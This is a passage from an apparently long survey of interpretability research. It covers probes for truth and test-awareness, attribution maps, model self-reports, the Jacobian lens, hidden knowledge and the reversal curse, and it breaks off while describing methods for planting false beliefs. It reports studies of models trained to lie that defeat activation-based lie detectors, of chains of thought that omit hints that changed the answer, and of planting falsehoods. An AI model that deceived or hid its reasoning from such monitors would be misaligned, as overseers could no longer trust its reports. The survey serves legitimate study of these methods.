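The wording of the prompts used to build a probe can matter more than the model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers usually build these probes by taking the difference between average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text the same throughout.

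Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the average cosine was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions would have a cosine near zero, so the wordings have something in common, but not enough to support comparisons between models. Across four models of different sizes, the correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another, although only the description of ordinary use had changed. Averaging over many wordings helps with this problem, but testing on more items doesn't.

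Noël didn't test truth probes, but researchers often build them the same way. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, found a similar weakness in probes for what a model represents about its own beliefs and other people's. They could decode these representations, but small changes to the prompt disturbed them. Testing a probe against the standard of uniformity therefore requires varying both the subject of the statements and the wording around them.

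### Reading a property and changing it

A probe's direction may also be the wrong one for an intervention. Suppose that true and false statements differ on average by 1 in each of two dimensions, but that statements of the same kind have nine times as much variance in the first dimension as in the second. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.11, 1), so it nearly ignores the noisy first dimension. But turning the average false statement into the average true one means adding (1, 1). Pushing the activations along the probe's direction hardly changes the first dimension, which later layers may depend on.

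Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two extremes in models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. To compare them fairly, they adjusted the strength of each intervention until all had the same effect on unrelated text. The best probes scored a random true answer above a random false one, or made the equivalent distinction for sentiment, roughly 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and property. The difference of averages did so only 60% to 89% of the time. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of averages. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, but directions in between did better still.

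If steering along a probe's direction has little effect, that doesn't show that the model makes no use of the property. Mendozza and Søgaard's positive steering result avoids this problem because their directions did change behaviour, but it is still unclear which property those directions represent.

### Probes trained on wrong answers

The most serious rival to truth is probability. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, group together all the ways in which a model might express the same answer, and call the group an answer basin. "Paris", "It's in Paris" and "the French capital" would belong to one basin. The mass of the basin is their total probability:

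mass of answer *a* = sum of the probabilities of all continuations that give *a*

In most of the experiments, the model chose from a fixed list of answers. The researchers calculated the masses from the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the answers. They propose that directions that seem to represent correctness or safety actually track this mass.

To test the idea, they trained linear probes on pairs of answers to science questions. Both answers in each pair were wrong, so the training data contained no contrast between right and wrong. The probe had to give a higher score to the answer with more mass. They then used the probe to choose answers to new questions, and compared its choices with a baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

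| Model | Baseline | Probe trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4 | 83.3 |

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right answer to a question, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two wrong answers. A probe trained on pairs of wrong answers like these two can learn to recognise which answer has the higher probability under the model. On a new question, the probe then picks the right answer simply because the model assigns it the highest probability.

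The researchers also trained probes with correct labels, but controlled which questions went into the training data. The probes beat the baseline on new questions when the right answers in the training data had more mass than the wrong ones, and fell below it when the right answers had less. This held for all 12 combinations of model and data set. In the second case, the probes had apparently learned to prefer unlikely answers.

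Steering showed the same pattern, although Yu and colleagues tested this only on Gemma-3-4B. They built a vector from the average difference between right and wrong answers and added it to the activations while the model processed its answer. Whichever answer was already more probable, right or wrong, gained more probability than the other. The vector seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference.

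### Is finding an answer likely the same as believing it?

These results count against the idea that such probes read *truth* from a model. They don't count in the same way against the idea that the probes read *belief*, because a probe for belief should reproduce the model's mistakes. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives a probability of 0.6 to "Sydney" and 0.3 to "Canberra", we would normally say it believes the capital is Sydney. A probe that picks "Canberra" would then misreport the model's belief, even though Canberra is the correct answer.

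When the wrong answers to a training question have more mass, the model usually gets the question wrong, so it may well not represent the right answer as right. A probe trained to prefer the right answers to these questions has to prefer answers that the model rejects. The mass and belief accounts both predict that such a probe will do badly on ordinary questions.

Mass is also a better candidate for a degree of belief than the probability of a single word, because it adds up different ways of giving the same answer and so depends less on phrasing. For an interpretivist, finding a state that tracks mass would be like finding the *z* in Smolin and Wilder's experiment inside the network.

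A model can give an answer high probability for reasons other than believing it. "The Shire" gets by far the most probability mass as the end of a sentence about where Frodo returned to. If a prompt tells the model to play a flat-earther, most of the mass will be on "flat" when it is asked about the Earth's shape. Mass measures a disposition to give an answer to one question in one setting, but on the dispositional account a belief must also show up in other tasks. Yu and colleagues applied their probes to new questions, but did not test whether the probes carried over from a question to its consequences. A state that tracked mass could fail the standard of coherence, because the model might favour "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is and "yes" when asked whether it is in Rome.

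Their steering result also makes the belief reading harder to defend. Shifting a belief should make a *particular* answer more likely, but their vector boosts whichever answer was already ahead, which is more like making the model more decisive.

The two readings make different predictions when a model is likely to say something it doesn't believe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing truth and lie probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the correct and incorrect answers being compared came from the same character. If the correct answers come from a different prompt, a probe can succeed by detecting the character instead of the falsehood.

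In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The models' written reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs, which also carried over to new tasks. When a prompt told models to lie, four detectors had all worked better on more capable models. On the trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities was much less accurate. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 82% when true and false cases count equally, though Cooney had chosen the models partly because their reasoning was readable. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

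The results of both studies are what we would expect if many of these probes mainly track what a model is inclined to say, but they don't show that the models lack a separate representation of what is true. A probe can miss such a representation. In the two-dimensional account of negation, probes failed on negated statements even though a direction for truth existed. A probe trained only on honest answers has the same problem, because what the model says and what it believes always match in the probe's training data.

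## What attribution maps and verbal explanations can establish

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance which property to look for. Attribution methods and verbal methods don't require this. Attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output, and people often display the scores as a heat map over a picture or a sentence. Verbal methods produce a description in words, either from the model itself or from a second network that reads its activations. People can take in both kinds of result at a glance, but can also easily over-interpret them.

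### Three ways to score an input

Suppose a model's score for "Paris" is *x* × *y*², where *x* is the strength of the word "Eiffel" in the input and *y* is the strength of "Tower". Both are normally 1, and a researcher can turn either down to 0. The score is 1 when both words are present and 0 if either is missing.

The **gradient** is the slope of the score for each input, which is *y*² = 1 for "Eiffel" and 2*xy* = 2 for "Tower". **Integrated gradients**, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017 and Dai and colleagues used to score neurons, adds up these slopes as both inputs rise together from a baseline of 0. When they reach *t*, the slopes are *t*² and 2*t*², so the totals are 1/3 and 2/3. A word's **Shapley value**, a measure from game theory, is the average amount it raises the score when the words are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Only the second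 word added raises the score, by 1, so each word gets 1/2.

| Method | Eiffel | Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All of these scores are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while Shapley values measure the effect of leaving words out. The last two methods are *complete*, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the real output and the output at the baseline. The gradient isn't complete, and if the output has already reached its maximum, the gradient can be zero for an input that mattered. But the complete methods depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contains "Tower", both give "Eiffel" a score of 1 and "Tower" a score of 0.

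### Maps that barely change

If a map shows what a network has learned, it should look different once the learning is gone. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only the positive signals passed back through the network, barely changed even with random weights in the upper layers. Some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network. A crisp outline of a bird in a map may therefore come from the picture rather than from anything the network knows about birds.

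Later work found problems with the test. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the failures may be due to the tasks. If only one part of each picture is informative, good maps of very different networks will highlight the same part. Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that units with large activations in the lower layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above them are random, so the maps should stay somewhat similar. They also showed that uninformative maps can easily do well on the test. Passing it is therefore only weak evidence for a method, though failing it badly is still a reason to distrust the method.

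Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, that are complete and *linear*, meaning that an input's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. For sufficiently flexible models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

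A single input is enough to see why. Compare two models:

f(*x*) = *x*

g(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*²

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the real input of 1, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 for both. But raising *x* slightly above 1 raises f and lowers g. The gradient distinguishes them, since the slope of g at 1 is −1, though it is misleading about larger changes. It suggests that lowering *x* to 0.5 would raise g to 1.5, when g stays at 1.

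The theorem proves that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs altered to answer it, which can work better than an attribution map.

Even a perfect attribution map would not show how the model interpreted the input. Suppose "Eiffel" and "Tower" were the words that mattered for "Paris". That would be true both of a model that links the tower to the city and of one that answers "Paris" for every French landmark. In the Othello network, a map might show that a prediction depends on the fifth move, but not whether the network represents the resulting disc as "black" or as "mine". In 2019, Cynthia Rudin gave the example of a husky photograph for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the map for "transverse flute". The network used the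 same parts of the picture for both scores, although it presumably did not classify the dog as a flute.

### A model's account of its own answer

A verbal explanation can express what an attribution map leaves out, but it may be false. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a correct way to add, but it doesn't match what they had found by tracing the model's computation, which used one path for size and another for the last digit. This isn't surprising, since the model's training texts contain many explanations of carrying and presumably none of its own internal method.

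Explanations written *before* an answer, known as chain of thought, might be more reliable because the model can use them to reach the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with prompts in which the right answer to every worked example was option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, both now well over a year old, mentioned the hint in 25% and 39% of those cases, respectively.

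A model can follow a hint without writing anything out, however. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that a model needs to compute one. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, those steps must contain much of the computation. Such text can be useful for detecting lies. Of Cooney's lie detectors, only the one that read the models' written reasoning still worked on models trained to deceive.

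A more recent experiment measures when a model's preference for an answer settles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write five lines and give its verdict in the last. At each token before the verdict, they calculated

δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

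from the probabilities the model would give to each verdict if it had to continue with one. They counted the preference as settled once δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, a confidence of about 88%, and never switched again. On average, this happened 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict in three versions of the task, and 31 tokens before it in a task that compared two sums. In eight cases the preference settled early on a wrong answer, so δ tracks what the model is going to answer, not what is true.

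Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this proves the written reasoning unfaithful, and the timing suggests that its faithfulness varies. In the basic version, the verdict came after about 43 tokens and the model's preference settled after about 26, so those first 26 tokens may well have helped to form it. In the comparison task, the model had written only five or six tokens before its preference settled. Text written after a decision can still be a true account of it, just as mathematicians write up proofs they have already found.

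### Asking afterwards

Asking a model later what it had in mind is riskier, because the question can create the state that the model then reports. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked which they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

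The model can't have made such a choice before the question. A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, and the text up to "DONE" was the same in every run. The model was therefore in the same state each time, and that state can't contain a choice of 3 in one run and 8 in another. The runs first differed when the program drew the answer at random from the model's probabilities. The model may have leaned towards 7 all along, but that would be a tendency common to every run rather than a choice made in one of them.

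When we ask a model to explain itself, the question affects the answer because the model computes new activations for each word of the question and answers from those. The question doesn't change the activations at earlier tokens, since each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. But the answer isn't guaranteed to describe those earlier activations.

The same models could reliably report a secret choice when the prompt stated one. When told it was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Once a randomly drawn answer had become part of the conversation, they stuck to it about 99% of the time, and their explanations justified it. When no choice had been stated, they gave different answers when asked at several points, such as 3, 7, 1 and 8. Shkolnikov's runs produced this kind of drift without any secret choice, though earlier researchers had interpreted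 it as a change in the model's belief about its secret.

### Decoders that describe activations

Another option is to have a network describe the original activation. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues insert the activation into a new prompt that leads the same model to describe its content. Other researchers train a second model to answer questions about activations. In a third design, the natural-language autoencoder, one network turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both networks when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

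All of these decoders have learned many facts of their own. Suppose one receives an activation that encodes only "Eiffel Tower" and writes "the Eiffel Tower, a landmark in Paris". "Paris" could come from the decoder's own weights. Requiring a second network to rebuild the activation from the text doesn't fully solve this, because a false or superfluous detail isn't penalized if the second network ignores it.

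Several controls help to separate the two sources:

- Give the decoder the original text but no activation. Whatever it still gets right is not evidence about the activation.
- Replace the activation with one from a different text. The description should change to match.
- Use a model that has learned something the decoder has not, for example one trained to place the tower in Rome. A decoder that still writes "Paris" is supplying the city itself.
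- Alter the activation in the respect described and see whether the model's own output changes accordingly.

Such controls are needed in practice. In 2025 Millicent Li and colleagues found that decoding methods could succeed on existing tests without access to the activations they were supposed to describe. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the decoder's knowledge rather than the studied model's.

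### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read words from activations without a second language model, so nothing else can supply the content. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a grid of slopes called a Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final residual stream would rise if one number in the stream at layer ℓ rose slightly. They average this grid over 1,000 prompts, and over the effects on the same token and all later ones:

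J(ℓ) = average of (change in a final vector ÷ change in the vector at layer ℓ)

The method reads an activation by multiplying it by J(ℓ) and applying the unembedding step, which gives a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves the vector unchanged. Suppose a middle layer encodes "spider" as (0, 1), but the vocabulary table's row for "spider" is (1, 0). The logit lens finds no match. If later layers typically swap the two entries, J(ℓ) has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and turns the activation into (1, 0), which matches.

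These are the same kind of slopes as in gradient attribution, but they lead forward to words the model might write instead of back to words it has read. Averaging them across many contexts shows which words the activation tends to make more likely, whether or not the model writes them this time. A single prompt would show only the activation's effect in that prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the method, describes the reading as an expectation over anticipated outputs.

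The lens assigns each token its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation as a sum of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, and call this sum the activation's J-space component. This component accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations.

### Changing what a model reports

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and when they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". This doesn't conflict with Shkolnikov's result, because the lens showed which word the model was about to produce at that point. It didn't show that the model had picked a sport as soon as it read the instruction.

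The researchers also tested whether this small component matters more than the rest of the activation. They took the model's average activation for a concept, relative to other concepts, and split it into a J-space component with 6% to 7% of the variance and a remainder with about 93%. Swapping the J-space components of two concepts brought the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders at the same strength did so in 5%, and in none when they held the relevant J-space readings fixed.

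The directions were chosen for their effect on words, so some effect on what the model writes is expected. It is more surprising that they also affect reasoning in which the model never writes the word. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it there with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

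The lens can also show when a later report depends on an earlier state. The researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" direction while it read the prompt. Claude later reported lightning, and it correctly reported the added concept in most trials with various concepts. The state was present before Claude answered, and changing it changed the report.

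Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also argues that Claude uses a shared representation of a country to answer different kinds of question. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. If Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the summary argues, the swap would have changed at most one answer. The full results are more mixed. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. A shared representation is also compatible with Elhelo and colleagues' finding that recall uses partly separate components for different question formats.

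### Content that a model uses but doesn't report

The swaps had no effect on some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of these tasks. The activations must therefore contain the language in at least one other form, which Claude uses to continue the text. In the terms used earlier, two vehicles have the same content, and reports depend on only one of them.

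Line lengths are an even clearer case. Claude can continue a text with lines of roughly the right length, so it must keep some kind of count. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

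So a question can affect a model's state in two different ways. Shkolnikov's question produced a choice that hadn't existed before. The question about line length led Claude to put information it could already use into a form it could report. In both cases the reportable state appeared because of the question, and only further experiments can show whether it came from information the model already had. A model that can't report something may therefore still have the information, but not in a reportable form during the current task.

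Removing the strongest J-space directions left Claude able to classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero. After the removal, it did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. This is evidence that the written steps helped Claude reach its answers, since they could apparently replace part of what had been removed.

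### What the lens misses

A word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also has the binding problem, since a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the method favours "coherent" features, roughly those with strong effects that stay consistent across contexts. A feature whose effects vary with context could largely disappear in the averaging. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of networks that use the same layers repeatedly, adds that the lens can't detect content that is stored but has no current effect on the output.

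It is also unclear how far the results extend to other models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda's group on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the results on concepts shared between languages replicated. The poetry and arithmetic results did not, which Nanda thinks could be because his group made mistakes or used a weaker model. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This could mean that the direction for France simply resembles the one for Paris, so that swapping the country changes the capital directly. In Claude, however, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which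 resemblance alone would not explain.

The comparison in the title is to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised systems. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels as well as important differences. In the same commentary, researchers at Eleos AI don't consider the case for a workspace conclusive. The evidence about reporting doesn't depend on that question, because the swaps changed Claude's answers whatever we call the directions.

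A model also seems better able to report the results of its steps than how it carries them out. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21, then 42, then 49 ranked highest in the lens. The lens does not show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. A model might therefore correctly report that it went through 21 and 42 but wrongly claim that it carried a 1.

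## When a model's answers and its internal states disagree

When Claude wrongly describes how it adds, the sum is still correct. The disagreement is more serious when a model's activations contain the right answer but it gives a wrong one, or when it asserts something that it seems to represent as false. Whether the model "knows" then depends on whether we mean that it contains the information, is able to answer correctly, or holds the belief.

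### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how a model ranks possible answers. For a given question, they list plausible answers, mark each as correct or incorrect, and choose a way of scoring them. Then

K = share of pairs (one correct answer, one incorrect) in which the correct answer has the higher score

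K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. A scoring method is *external* if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and *internal* if it can also use activations. A model has **hidden knowledge** of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than any external method.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three scores for each of six answers, using Google's Gemma 2 9B. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, the second is the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and the third comes from a linear probe.

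| Answer | Writes it | Judges it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, although it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half. K depends only on the order, so a model can have perfect knowledge by this definition even if the probe would reject every answer.

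Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers per question from each model and trained the probe on other questions. The probe gave a higher average K than any of the three external methods for every model and type of question. Its advantage over the best of them averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list.

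This last result is hard to explain if the probe tracks how probable an answer is, as Yu and colleagues proposed for other probes. An answer that never comes up in 1,000 attempts has almost no probability, so a probe that tracked probability should rank it near the bottom.

In these cases the model contains the information but can't give the answer, and it is less clear whether it has a belief. We say someone with a name on the tip of her tongue knows it, partly because she would accept the right name and reject the wrong ones. Gemma accepts "Volvo Buses" when asked, but it accepts "BMW Group" with the same probability. The ranking the probe finds doesn't guide what Gemma writes or accepts, so it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

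### A model that always says yes

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to beat *every* external one, and Gekhman and colleagues could try only a few. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked more closely at how much a model's output probabilities reveal. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, some premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered "YES" for all 1,200 conclusions, but only half were valid. Each of the others contained one change that made it invalid, usually an added or removed negation.

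A linear probe on the activations at layer 18 scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96.4% of the time, and its accuracy was 89.8%. The researchers trained it on 29 of 30 patterns of proof and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each pattern. They also measured the margin m, which is the score of "YES" minus the score of "NO" (Zhang and colleagues' δ). Without any probe, m ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 88.7% of the time. The model answers "YES" whenever m is above zero, but the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero and even the lowest was positive, so the model answered "YES" every time. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one a margin of 2, the model answers "YES" to both, although a threshold of 3 would separate them. Moving the threshold to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, again on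 patterns of proof that the researchers hadn't used to choose it.

Does the model know which conclusions are valid, or did the probe learn this from labelled examples? The same kind of probe scored no more than 60% on the first few layers, so it can't be working out validity from the words by itself. The margin is even better evidence that the model knows, because it involves no trained probe.

The probe's score doesn't reflect only logic, though. A probe still reached 81.7% when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt. Judging whether a conclusion follows requires the premises, so this result probably arose because many of the invalid conclusions sound less plausible. When the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles, the probe scored 91.5% with the premises and 59.2% without them. So the model does represent something about whether a conclusion follows from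 its premises, but less than the 96.4% figure suggests.

On the ability account, we have to decide which conditions count. Philosophers often point out that a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break when dropped. The model's ability may be similarly masked. It got 81.4% right with four worked examples in the prompt, mainly because the examples brought the average margin back to zero. It got 90.2% right when it could reason in writing. Without such help, it says yes to both a conclusion and its negation, so it is hard to attribute to it any belief about either.

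The gap between answers and activations nearly disappeared in a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which answered 93.2% of the questions correctly, against 95.0% for a probe of its activations. Qwen3-8B answered only 84.8% correctly, largely because 113 of its responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Their evidence comes from yes-or-no questions about short proofs, where the only margin to correct is the one between yes and no. Adjusting a single threshold would not make Gemma write "Volvo Buses". But they also had models write their own conclusions, and ten visible properties of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. A list of company names offers fewer such clues, so this problem probably affects Gekhman and colleagues'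 result less.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Gemma was much better at judging "Volvo Buses" than at producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this difference develops. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models on these sentences and tested them after every pass through the data. Some questions asked for the answer, and others offered an answer and asked whether it was correct.

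All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed quickly, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off. When the researchers replaced the answers, for example with a new cure for the disease, the models stopped giving the old answer but accepted either the old or the new one as correct when it was offered.

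A single weak link could explain the difference, as it could for the question formats that Elhelo and colleagues compared. Suppose training has raised the probability of the right answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will almost never produce that answer, but it is now a thousand times more probable than a wrong one, which may be enough for the model to recognise it. This could also explain the replaced facts. The model recalls the answer with the strongest link but may recognise any answer whose link is strong enough, and the old link can stay above that level after the new one has overtaken it.

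Davidson and colleagues added their facts by fine-tuning, but they found similar patterns in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. When offered scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Neither test alone settles whether it knows a result. On the ability account, it can recognize the right score for more games than it can recall, and a report on its knowledge should give the results of both tests.

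The models that accept both cures are a bigger problem for belief-based accounts of knowledge. If the question has only one correct answer, anyone who believes the new answer should reject the old one. Under Fierro and colleagues' strict conditions, such a model doesn't fully believe either answer, even though it always names the new cure when asked.

### Facts that work in one direction

Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on which part of the fact the question mentions, as with Tom Cruise and his mother. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test on invented people. The models learned sentences like "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", always with the name first. When the prompt gave Barrington's description instead, her name was no more probable than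 a random one.

A transformer can't run a stored link backwards, so it has to learn the reverse direction separately, and next-token training doesn't encourage that. When the network processes the sentence about Daphne Barrington, training adjusts the weights to make the film's title more probable after her name. The network doesn't have to predict her name from the title, because the title comes later in the sentence, so this training doesn't directly build a link from the film back to her.

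Several findings support this explanation:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. They also explain why more data doesn't solve the problem. Most facts are rare, so even the whole internet may state many of them in only one order.
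- *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that models can understand inverse relations, such as parent and child, and still fail. Training on both orders largely removed the failures.

A model that answers in both directions may store the fact as two separate records. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had overcome the reversal curse through other training methods. These models succeeded only if training had required them to predict the name, and their activations suggested that they stored the two directions separately. But *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the mix of training data raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. The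 failure therefore isn't inevitable in models that read from left to right.

Not every failed reversal is a mistake. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, a model that has learned that Lyon is a city in France could complete "A city in France is" with "Paris" and still be correct.

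The problem is smaller in recent models but hasn't gone away. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The paper concludes that the models have the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. This doesn't follow, because a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, but can't name him when asked who her son is, can still pick him from a list by recalling the mother of each person listed.

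If a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, its weights still contain the fact, since a researcher could try every celebrity's name and see which leads to Mary Lee Pfeiffer. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" describe the same state of affairs. If a belief is an attitude to that state of affairs, the model has some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks others. It is more accurate to say that the model can get from the son to the mother than to say that it knows the fact or doesn't know it.

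### Planted falsehoods

Researchers can also create a belief on purpose and check how much it behaves like an ordinary one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, which ranged from news that a model could easily accept to "Gravity follows an inverse cube law". They compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting:** they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the best one.
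- **Direct editing:** they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights much as ROME does.
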